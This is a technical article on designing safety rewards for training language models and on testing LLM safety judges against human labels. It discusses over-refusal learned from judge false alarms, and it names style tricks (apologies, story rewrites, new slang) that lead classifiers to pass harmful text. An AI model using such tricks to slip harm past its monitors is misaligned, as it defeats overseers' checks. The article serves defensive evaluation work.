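OpenAI's safe-completions method, published in August 2025, multiplies helpfulness by the severity-graded safety score described earlier (r = h × s). A safety score of 0 cancels any helpfulness, but an intermediate score from an uncertain judge can also change which answer gets the higher reward. If the judge had given the missed answer about cars a safety score of 0.5, that answer's reward would have been 0.45, below the safe partial answer's 0.6. Any safety score below about 0.67 would have put the safe partial answer ahead.

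The product also gives a model an incentive to help when it can't answer in full. The helpfulness score credits safe alternatives too, so a refusal that offers a useful one gets a higher reward than the 0.2 for a bare refusal.

Yuan and colleagues first tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They shared an architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one had learned to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. Both models wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale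 from 1 to 4. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

Much of that gain in helpfulness follows from the scale. A hard refusal gets 1, the lowest mark, and an answer that offers concrete alternatives gets 3. One version had been trained to give hard refusals and the other to offer concrete alternatives.

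The researchers also compared o3, which OpenAI trained with refusals, with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the comparison is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

A model supplied the reward and also graded most of these outcomes, so the evaluation could easily miss a harm that the training judge had overlooked. As a partial check, three to five people reviewed each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own standards rather than OpenAI's policy.

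| Comparison | Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

These results strongly suggest that the improvement isn't just an artefact of the grader, at least for illicit behaviour. They don't show how much of it came from multiplying the scores. The controlled experiment also changed the supervised fine-tuning examples, and the refusal version's reward depended on whether it had refused correctly, so the experiment didn't compare a product of the scores with a well-chosen sum.

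Grading by severity may also have made the remaining failures less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. We would expect this from a reward that penalizes worse violations more, although here too the models differ in many other ways.

### Letting the judge veto a response

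A veto makes sense when no amount of helpfulness should make up for a violation. *SafeSearch* (2025) uses one to train agents that search the web. On safety prompts, an unsafe final answer gets a fixed negative score, and a safe one gets a score that rises with its helpfulness. A separate term rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones, because an agent can search for something dangerous and still write a harmless answer.

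The Qwen Team compared a safety-only reward with a veto when it trained Qwen3-4B using Qwen3Guard's verdicts. The safety-only reward was 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other. With the model's reasoning mode off, training on this reward raised the share of responses that a general judge rated safe from 47.5% to 99.7%. It also raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing was the easiest way to be safe.

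The second reward, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, starts from the score of a separate helpfulness model. An unsafe response can score at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while any other response keeps its helpfulness score. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, below where it had started, and the general judge's safety figure fell to the 86.5% reported earlier. Safety may have fallen partly because the model was answering instead of refusing. All the training prompts were harmful, and answering a harmful prompt safely is harder than declining it.

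The cap on refusals also fixes the problem with the −10 penalty in the car example. If the bare refusal scores −5 instead of 0.2, its advantage drops from 0.50 to −0.36, and the safe partial answer's advantage rises to 0.89. A refusal still scores higher than an unsafe answer, so it remains the best choice when the model has no safe answer to give. One drawback of the Qwen Team's design is that both rewards also applied Qwen3Guard to the model's reasoning, which creates the pressure to hide bad intentions that OpenAI tries to avoid.

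Research outside safety gives another reason to use the safety verdict as a veto rather than a weighted term. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one regardless of the weights. They give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a similar failure in a search agent trained on a linear sum of rewards. The total reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and making the other rewards depend on a correct answer fixed the problem. Han and colleagues similarly suggest counting their heart reactions only in responses that score well on helpfulness.

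In safety training, it isn't obvious which objective is easier, because a capable model can easily write a useful answer to a harmless question and can also easily refuse everything. A veto on unsafe answers stops the model from earning reward for dangerous help but doesn't discourage refusals, so the Qwen Team needed its second cap.

### How false alarms teach over-refusal

Suppose the prompt is the harmless question about stealing a base in baseball. Three of the four responses answer it well, with h = 0.9, and the fourth is a bare refusal with h = 0.2. If the judge reacts to the word "stealing" and flags all three good answers, their products are 0 and the refusal's is 0.2. That reward is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also small, so the refusal's advantage is 1.73, larger than any in the car example. The update then pushes the model strongly towards refusing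 the question.

When the reward is a product, scattered false alarms do less damage than a judge that consistently flags a topic or a word. If the judge flags only one or two of the three good answers, the refusal still scores below the group's average, and training makes it less likely. Under a harsh veto with a penalty of −10, however, a single false alarm lowers the average enough to make the refusal's advantage positive, at 0.48.

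A false alarm has little effect on the sum with a weight of 0.2. A good answer that the judge wrongly flags still scores 0.9, against 0.4 for the refusal. The safety score's small influence let the harmful answer win even when the judge caught it, but here it limits the damage from the judge's mistakes. The more strongly a formula penalizes answers the judge flags, the more a false alarm lowers the reward for a good answer, so a developer who chooses a product or a veto needs a judge with high precision on harmless requests. Grading by severity helps, since a good answer that the judge marks down to 0.5 still earns 0.45 under a product and beats the refusal.

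In an early run at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues found that after the first round of PPO on human safety data, the model had a perfect safety score but refused every permissible request in their evaluation set. This happened because the labeled data had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The researchers had asked annotators for varied completions but hadn't said how many permissible requests should come with a badly rated refusal, and only a third did. The reward model therefore learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

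To fix this, the researchers added a refusal, ranked below the ideal answer, to every permissible request in the data. The human-data model in the results above was trained on this version and still refused about 15% of such requests. A reward that applies the rules directly has less of this problem, because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy model produces one. It still depends on the grader, and as the team used larger graders, safety stayed about the same and over-refusal fell.

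Some developers penalise over-refusal explicitly. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that read images as well as text. The reward is a sum dominated by safety, with a separate deduction when the model refuses a harmless request. GPT-4o-mini judges the safety of the final answer. An earlier version included an efficiency term, borrowed from other work, that discouraged the model from asking for clarification when a request looked risky. The final version keeps that term but gives it little weight.

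Others choose the reward by the type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmful prompts with a moderation classifier, and responses to harmless or ambiguous ones with a general preference model that favours completing the task. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using the preference model for all prompts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards refusals of malicious requests, penalises refusals of benign ones, and adds a bonus for benign answers of above-average quality. Weaker but safe answers to benign requests get no bonus but are not penalised, because a negative score might outweigh the safety signal.

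When a reward depends on the type of prompt, harmless prompts must be labeled correctly, because a wrong label rewards the opposite of the intended behavior. When Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, people agreed with only 85% of the automatic "permissible" labels. On the remaining prompts, the reward encouraged the model to comply with requests that people thought it should refuse.

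## Testing the judge against human labels before training

No way of combining the scores can make up for a judge that misses harm, so a developer should measure the judge's errors before the policy model starts learning from them. The test compares the judge's verdicts with human labels for the same responses:

1. Sample responses from the policy model that the pipeline will train, using the training prompts and the same sampling settings.
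2. Choose responses for labelling, taking a larger share of those that look harmful.
3. Have at least two people label each response under the content policy that the judge applies, without seeing the judge's verdict.
4. Measure how often the people agree, and settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Run the judge with the exact prompt, model version and threshold planned for training, then compute recall and precision for each type of harm.

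Published checks can be much less thorough. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 responses to check an automated judge. The researchers acknowledge that one person's labels can't show whether people would agree with each other. They also compared three versions of the judge's prompt, but note that agreement among those versions doesn't measure agreement with people.

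### When three responses in a hundred are harmful

Suppose the policy model writes 10,000 responses, of which 300 are harmful. Suppose also that the judge has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses it flags) of 0.02. That recall is near the top of the range that *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports for three general judges, 0.06 to 0.65.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
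|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 194 | 374 |
| Passed | 120 | 9,506 | 9,626 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The judge flags only one harmless response in 50, but there are so many harmless responses that its false alarms outnumber its correct flags. Of its 374 flags, 180 are correct, a precision of 48%. If half of the 10,000 responses were harmful, the same judge would catch 3,000 and raise 100 false alarms, for a precision of 97%. A developer who measures precision on a balanced test set will therefore underestimate the share of flags that are false alarms during training.

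Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful here. This judge gets 96.9% of responses right, while a judge that passed everything would get 97.0%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing judges by Youden's J instead, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. J is 0.58 for the judge in the example and 0 for the one that passes everything.

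Collot and colleagues wanted a judge that could compare how often different models misbehave, and J suits that purpose. J is less suitable for choosing a reward, because it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In the example, a point of recall is 3 responses and a point of false alarms is 97. The developer still has to decide how many needless penalties to accept for each harmful response caught.

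### Finding the missed harm

Recall is harder to measure than precision because the harmful responses that the judge missed are mixed in with the harmless ones it passed. In the example, only one passed response in 80 is harmful. If people label only the flagged responses, they can calculate precision but not recall. If they label a random sample of all responses, they need about 3,300 labels to find 100 harmful ones.

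A second judge of a different kind can narrow the search for harmful responses that the first judge missed. Suppose it flags 500 of the 9,626 responses that the first judge passed, and people find 90 of them harmful. People also label a random 1,000 of the remaining 9,126 and find 3 harmful ones. Each of those 3 represents about nine responses, so the first judge missed an estimated 90 + 27 = 117. It caught 180 harmful responses, so its estimated recall is 180 / 297, or about 61%. Counting the 3 without weighting them would give 66%.

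The estimate of 27 is uncertain because it rests on three responses. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 80, which would put recall between about 51% and 65%. The random sample requires reading 1,000 responses to find three, but without it the test can't detect harm that both judges miss.

A judge that catches all 100 harmful responses in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, because a judge with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty grows when the developer divides the results by type of harm. If the test has ten harmful responses of one type, catching all ten is still compatible with a miss rate of about 26% for that type. It makes sense to collect most of the labels for the types where a miss would do the most damage.

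### Estimating how much harm the model produces

A developer can also use the judge's error rates to work back from its flags to the true rate of harm. The judge flags some harmful responses and some harmless ones, so:

> flag rate = recall × harm rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − harm rate)

Rearranging gives:

> harm rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0374 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.03, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flag rate.

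When harm is rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate can greatly distort the harm estimate. If the developer had measured a false-alarm rate of 0.03 instead of 0.02, the estimated harm rate would be 1.3%. Labels on harmless responses are therefore especially valuable, although measuring recall requires labels on harmful ones. Under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the best split in the example is about nine harmless responses for every harmful one. Even with 900 harmless and 100 harmful responses labeled, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from roughly 1% to 5%.

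The developer would do better to ignore the judge and estimate the harmful rate directly from the labels. If people label 1,000 random responses and find 30 harmful ones, the interval is about 2% to 4%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based directly on the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. In the example, the correction is mainly worth using if the developer can reuse one set of labels for many estimates.

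Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. It starts with human labels for a random sample, then uses the judge to correct for the sample having more or less harm than average. Suppose people find that 3.4% of 1,000 random responses are harmful, while the judge flags 4.1% of that sample and 3.74% of all 10,000 responses. The sample probably contains a little more harm than average, so the estimate should be lower than 3.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends a version called PPI++ when the judge is reasonably good, and in this example it gives an estimate of about 3.2%. The size of the adjustment depends on the judge's quality, and a useless judge has almost no effect on the estimate.

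Prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample contains extra harmful responses and the developer doesn't weight for them. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula partly because it avoids this problem. But the formula requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled sample and in the full set. If a second judge selected the extra harmful responses because they were obvious, the first judge will probably catch a larger share of them than of ordinary harmful responses, and its measured recall will be too high.

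### Why a judge can fail on another model's responses

Error rates can also change with the model that writes the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this by giving 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some requests were made plainly, and the rest used four kinds of automated attack.

The researchers labelled 2,370 of the responses themselves, and workers from the annotation service Labelbox labelled 4,272. The total is 6,642, which matches the conference abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although one passage in the paper says 6,442. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. By that standard, 1,437 responses (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

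The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and a HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2. All four are purpose-built safety judges, so the results are only indirect evidence about general-purpose judges. The comparison covered changes that a judge's original validation may leave out: the attack, the "victim" model that wrote the response, and the harmful behaviour requested.

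Accuracy varied with all three. To compare attacks and models, the researchers used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict didn't fix this. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. For some requested behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, so a vote among judges can't replace human labels.

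These results are alarming, but the sample was unusually hard. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over everything the models wrote would probably be much higher. According to the labels, 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, but how much harm it missed can't be measured from this sample. People also rated whether the model was willing to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that rated whether a response gave real help would have scored lower because it applied a different standard.

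The researchers propose several remedies for safety evaluations. One is to multiply an attack's measured success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest measured success rate to last place. They also recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before concluding that an attack worked.

The paper also comes with two datasets. ReliableBench contains the 41 behaviours that the judges assessed most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%, up from a starting figure that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one judge got right. JudgeStressTest is probably more useful for choosing a reward judge, because the judge has to handle whatever the policy model writes during training, including the hard cases. Multiplying by precision corrects only for false alarms,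 not for missed harm.

A judge can fail on a new model partly because it relies on style. If one model begins every refusal with an apology, a judge could do well on its responses by treating an apology as a sign of safety. But that judge would wrongly rate another model's responses as safe if they apologise and then give the harmful instructions.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that Llama Guard 3's F1 score varied widely with the model that wrote the responses, even among older models. It was 60.0 on Llama 2's responses and 91.2 on Starling's. Llama 2 refuses many harmful requests, which may explain part of the difference, since F1 tends to fall when harmful responses are rare.

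If a judge's error rates differ between the models it grades, correcting both models' scores with the same rates can reverse their ranking. Fiedler tested this on exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

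This test measured factual knowledge, not safety. But a policy model can also change its style during training, so a developer who keeps using the original error rates may conclude that the model has improved when it hasn't. The developer therefore needs to keep checking the judge against human labels as training continues.

### Keeping some labels out of tuning

A judge can also look better than it is if the developer tuned its prompt on the test set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026), a field report, describes a judge that rated code quality, not safety, on a scale of 1 to 5. It reached 80% exact agreement with human scores on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

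The drop could have explanations other than overfitting to the small set. People had scored only the 15 directories, while a model tuned to match their scores had labelled the other 39. Chance may also have contributed, since 80% agreement on 15 directories is 12 matches, and a judge with a true agreement rate as low as 52% could plausibly match 12 of the labels. Even so, the report is a good argument for setting aside some labelled responses before adjusting the prompt and using them only for the final test.

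In Wahi's experiments, four rounds of rewriting the scoring instructions didn't improve agreement. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% under the same scoring rules. A safety judge may benefit from the same change, unless the reward uses the judge's probabilities, because reasoning first tends to make them extreme.

### Checking the judge's probabilities

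A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the responses it gives a 90% probability of being harmful should be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, a developer groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a judge is 95% confident about 100 responses and right about 80 of them, that group's gap is 15 percentage points.

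Liu and colleagues measured calibration error for nine dedicated classifiers on 12 public test sets. The average error on responses ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and several classifiers gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

This overconfidence turns a graded reward into something close to pass or fail. It also undermines a pipeline that sends uncertain cases to a second judge, because cases the first judge gets wrong with high confidence never reach the second.

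Temperature scaling can make the judge's confidence better match its accuracy. The developer divides the judge's raw scores (logits) by a constant fitted to labelled data. With a constant of 2, for instance, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The ranking of the responses stays the same, so scaling doesn't help the judge distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones.

Calibration also depends on how common harm is. On the balanced test set described earlier, a flag was correct 97% of the time, so 97% would have been the right probability of harm for a flagged response. Among the policy model's own responses, of which only 3% were harmful, a flag was correct 48% of the time. A well-calibrated judge also isn't necessarily useful. If a judge gave every one of the policy model's responses a 3% probability of harm, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a developer couldn't use it to identify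 the harmful ones.

### When people disagree

So far we have treated the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. Suppose someone labels all 10,000 responses in the example and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. That adds 97 false "harmful" labels, and the judge correctly passes about 95 of those responses. Its measured recall falls from 60% to 46%, although its performance hasn't changed.

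A second person should check every response the first person labelled harmful and a sample of those labelled harmless. Checking only the responses where the first person and the judge disagree would miss the mistakes they share and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

High agreement between people can also be misleading when harm is rare. If two people each marked 3% of responses as harmful at random, they would still agree on 94%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them. If those 90 had the same mix of harmful and harmless responses as the whole dataset, kappa would be about 0.85, which is high, though 90 is a small sample.

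Human labelers can disagree because the policy allows more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a user who sounds unhappy asks about sleeping tablets, and the response quotes the maximum dose from the leaflet. Three of five labelers might call the response unsafe and two might call it safe. If the majority decides the label, a judge that calls the response safe is scored as wrong, even though two labelers agree with it.

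*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items have more than one correct rating, so comparing judges against a single "gold" label can mislead. The correction Lee and colleagues recommend doesn't address this, because it assumes that people agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements.

Human disagreement also makes a judge's accuracy harder to interpret. If two careful people agree on 85% of borderline responses, a judge that agrees with one of them on 85% of those responses does about as well as another person would. A judge that agrees with that person 95% of the time might only have learned their labeling habits.

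Developers should keep each person's label and report the judge's recall separately for responses that everyone labeled harmful. If recall is low on those, the judge needs improvement. If people repeatedly disagree about the same kind of response, the policy probably needs a clearer rule, and the developer should write one before collecting more labels.

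## Harmful outputs that a general judge tends to miss

If a judge has a recall of 60%, the 40% of harmful responses it misses tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of response. The overall recall figure doesn't show which kinds these are, so a developer has to test for each one separately.

### What judges usually catch

Judges do best when a single response openly breaks a familiar rule. If a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour and the model writes one, the text being judged contains the whole violation, and almost any content policy forbids such letters.

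In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested Selene Mini on 100 human-labelled responses. Selene Mini is a small model trained to evaluate text in general rather than safety in particular. It missed 3 of the 50 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 8 of the 50 harmless ones. Its 94% recall is far above the 6% to 65% that Gao reported for three general judges, so the choice of test set matters a lot.

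General judges also seem more consistent on violence and crime than on professional advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general judges assess the same answers in English and five other languages. The judges' safety verdicts varied less across languages when the request was about violence or crime. But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the answers, mostly refused those requests, so the result mainly shows that judges recognise a refusal in several languages. It is weak evidence that they would catch a violent answer.

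Even a familiar subject can be hard for a general judge to assess. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general judges which of two responses was safer. The judges agreed with people on 66% to 78% of pairs about child sexual abuse material, but on only 47% to 59% of pairs about self-harm. The judges and people disagreed partly because the researchers encouraged people to pick the better-written of two equally safe responses but told the judges to call a tie.

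### Harm in a reassuring style

Features of style other than apologies can also mislead a judge. Eiras and colleagues told a language model to rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, a news report or a story without changing the meaning. A person who relabelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them. The researchers then tested four dedicated classifiers on the rewrites, so the results are only indirect evidence about general judges. The table shows the share of the 50 harmful responses that each classifier missed.

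| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The story style tripled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate, a rise of 24 percentage points. All three classifiers that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, so the style seems to have made them more likely to label any response safe. Llama Guard 3 had slightly fewer misses and more false alarms. Each response accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. Deliberate attacks impaired the classifiers much more, and one made WildGuard label every harmful response safe.

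Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested general judges directly, but measured shifts in preference rather than missed harm. They added an apology to the start of a copy of a response and asked the judges which version was safer. The right answer was a tie, because the rest of the text was unchanged. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate was about 98 percentage points higher than the original's. With GPT-4o, the gap was 83 points. Command R Plus almost always called a tie, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

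That test exaggerates the danger for a real pipeline, because the two responses were nearly identical and gave the judge little else to compare. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this raised the apologetic model's win rate by 15 percentage points. Nine of the 11 judges shifted by more than 2 points. Changing the order of the responses had an even larger effect on some judges, and shifted Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points. Longer wording had almost no effect, and a made-up citation usually made the judge less likely to prefer a response.

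Larger models weren't consistently steadier. In the realistic test, the apology moved Llama 3 70B's results by 6 points and Llama 3 8B's by 12, but in the tie test the larger model was more easily swayed. Agreement with people didn't predict steadiness either. Llama 3 70B agreed with people more than any other single judge, at 71%, while Command R Plus, which the apology hardly affected, had the joint lowest agreement, at 62%. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for a current judge will probably differ.

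A developer can easily repeat this test by taking 100 responses that people labelled harmful, rewriting each in a few styles, having a person confirm that the harm is still there, and counting how many the judge now passes. Doing the same with harmless responses measures the change in false alarms. If style does affect the verdicts, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking the judge narrower questions, such as whether the response contains misinformation. They didn't test this, but it fits OpenAI's experience with propositions.

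### Context and policies that the judge ignores

Some text is harmful only in light of information that the judge doesn't have or doesn't use. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes. The judge may not know what a word or event refers to, or it may understand the text but apply its own idea of harm instead of the developer's policy. The researchers tested ten general models and three judges trained for safety. They focused on users' requests but found broadly similar patterns when the judges read responses.

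One sensitivity test measures how many verdicts change when the judge gets an explanation of an unfamiliar term. For example, a judge might not know that "alky" is a new slang word for alcohol that people use to get past keyword filters. The test used 194 English requests that depended on slang or events from after July 2024. Adding short explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. The open model GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 got slightly worse.

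Explaining local terms did not consistently help the judges on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The researchers think most judges could already interpret them. Irrelevant explanations did little damage on either dataset, so a developer risks little by adding a glossary of recent slang to the judge's prompt.

The steerability test measures how many verdicts change when the policy changes. One altered policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other banned any mention of a sensitive subject, so even asking where to find help with self-harm became a violation. These changes should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed only 5% on average.

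Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy. The judges had evidently been relying on an idea of harm learned in training, which happened to match the original policy. Developers with ordinary policies might never notice this, but those with unusual rules, such as a ban on discussing alcohol, could get verdicts that ignore them.

Alloula and colleagues mostly don't separate missed harm from false alarms, but we can infer the direction of the errors from the altered policies. The strict policy only reclassifies safe requests as unsafe, so a judge that sticks to its old verdicts will miss harm. Under the other policy, a judge will miss harm if it ignores the new rule on sexual content and raise false alarms if it ignores the one on self-harm.

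Judges could follow strange rules when the rules had nothing to do with safety. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judged more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. The researchers then reran their altered safety policies without mentioning safety, asking the judges to sort texts into category 1 or category 2. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had when the policies mentioned safety.

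This neutral wording is worth trying, but it can also make a judge less accurate. When the judges read both requests and responses, the wording improved balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless texts passed) in five of six comparisons, by up to 7 percentage points. In the sixth, which applied the strict policy to the multilingual data, balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 49%, no better than guessing.

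GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least. Steerability didn't correlate with accuracy under the normal policy, so a standard comparison with human labels can't reveal it. To test steerability, a developer can collect responses whose correct label depends on a single rule, then run the judge with the rule, without it and with the rule reversed. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge isn't using the rule.

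Safety can also depend on who the user is. Alloula and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which judges such as Llama Guard missed a great deal of harm when they had to consider the user's profile.

### Manipulation in companion chats

Companion apps offer a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. If the chatbot writes "I suppose you have better people to talk to", that could be a joke or an attempt to make a lonely user feel guilty about leaving. The judge can't tell which from the words alone, so it has to infer how the message is likely to affect this user.

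*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Each model sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to about 86% for GPT-4o, and turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't consistently help. In the table, precision is the share of the conversations a model placed in a category that belonged there.

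| Category | Highest precision of any model | Models with precision below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 98% | 1 of 20 |
| Substance abuse | 99% | 2 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 92% | 9 |
| Control | 91% | 11 |
| Physical aggression | 88% | 14 |
| Verbal aggression | 92% | 15 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 93% | 17 |
| Manipulation | 75% | 20 |
| No harm | 100% | 16 |

No model reached 80% precision on manipulation. However, these figures measure how well the models sorted harms into categories, and a model that labelled a case of control as "manipulation" would still have flagged it as harmful. Ren and colleagues don't report recall by category, so we don't know how much manipulation the judges passed as harmless.

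The last row is the best evidence of missed harm. Low precision on "no harm" means that the model called some harmful conversations harmless, although the researchers take it as a sign that models flag too many harmless ones. For 16 of the 20 models, more than a fifth of the "no harm" verdicts were wrong. Not many misses are needed to produce that error rate, because only 465 of the conversations were harmless. A judge with GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 25% would fall below 80% precision after passing about 5% of the harmful conversations.

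The models also flagged harmless conversations as harmful. The rate of these false alarms ranged from 3% for the small model Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, which passed only 48 of the 465 harmless conversations. Mistral's precision on "no harm" was perfect because it hardly ever used the label. In one harmless conversation, the user and Replika acted out a scene in which a man drags someone away, and some models labelled it physical aggression.

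The dataset also leaves out harm that most models miss. The researchers used six models to screen 43,851 conversations and kept only those that at least four models flagged. One person assigned the labels, then revised them after seeing the models' predictions, which probably made the models look more accurate.

A developer can avoid the first problem by having people label a random sample of companion chats that no model has screened. They can also test the judge on matched pairs of chats that contain the same message in different contexts. For example, a plea to stay might be harmless after a user says goodnight in a playful role-play, but manipulative after a user says the app is making them miserable. If the judge gives both the same verdict, it isn't accounting for the relationship between the user and the companion.

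### Harm that takes expertise to recognise

A reply about sleeping tablets might be polite and give the correct dose, but omit that the tablets are dangerous when taken with another medicine the user has mentioned. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, so the judge can catch the problem only by identifying the missing warning.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared model judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. When a judge called an answer complete but a clinician found an omission, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of that omission in 49% to 77% of cases. The rate was highest when the judge used the coarsest scale. In about 80% of false alarms, the judge's objection was unrelated to anything the clinician had noted. These percentages don't show how common either kind of error was, and they are approximate because another model sorted the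 explanations.

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), model judges looked for invented or missing content in a mental-health chatbot's replies. The task was hard even for people, with individual human annotators reaching an F1 score of 0.536, but the judges reached only 0.169. A conventional classifier using features based on clinical knowledge scored 0.717 on invented content and 0.637 on omissions.

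Financial and other regulated advice is harder to assess because judges disagree about what counts as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested judges on 300 answers from this area and from automated decision-making. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges called far fewer unsafe. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same safety verdict in all six languages. It had also written the answers, which may partly explain this.

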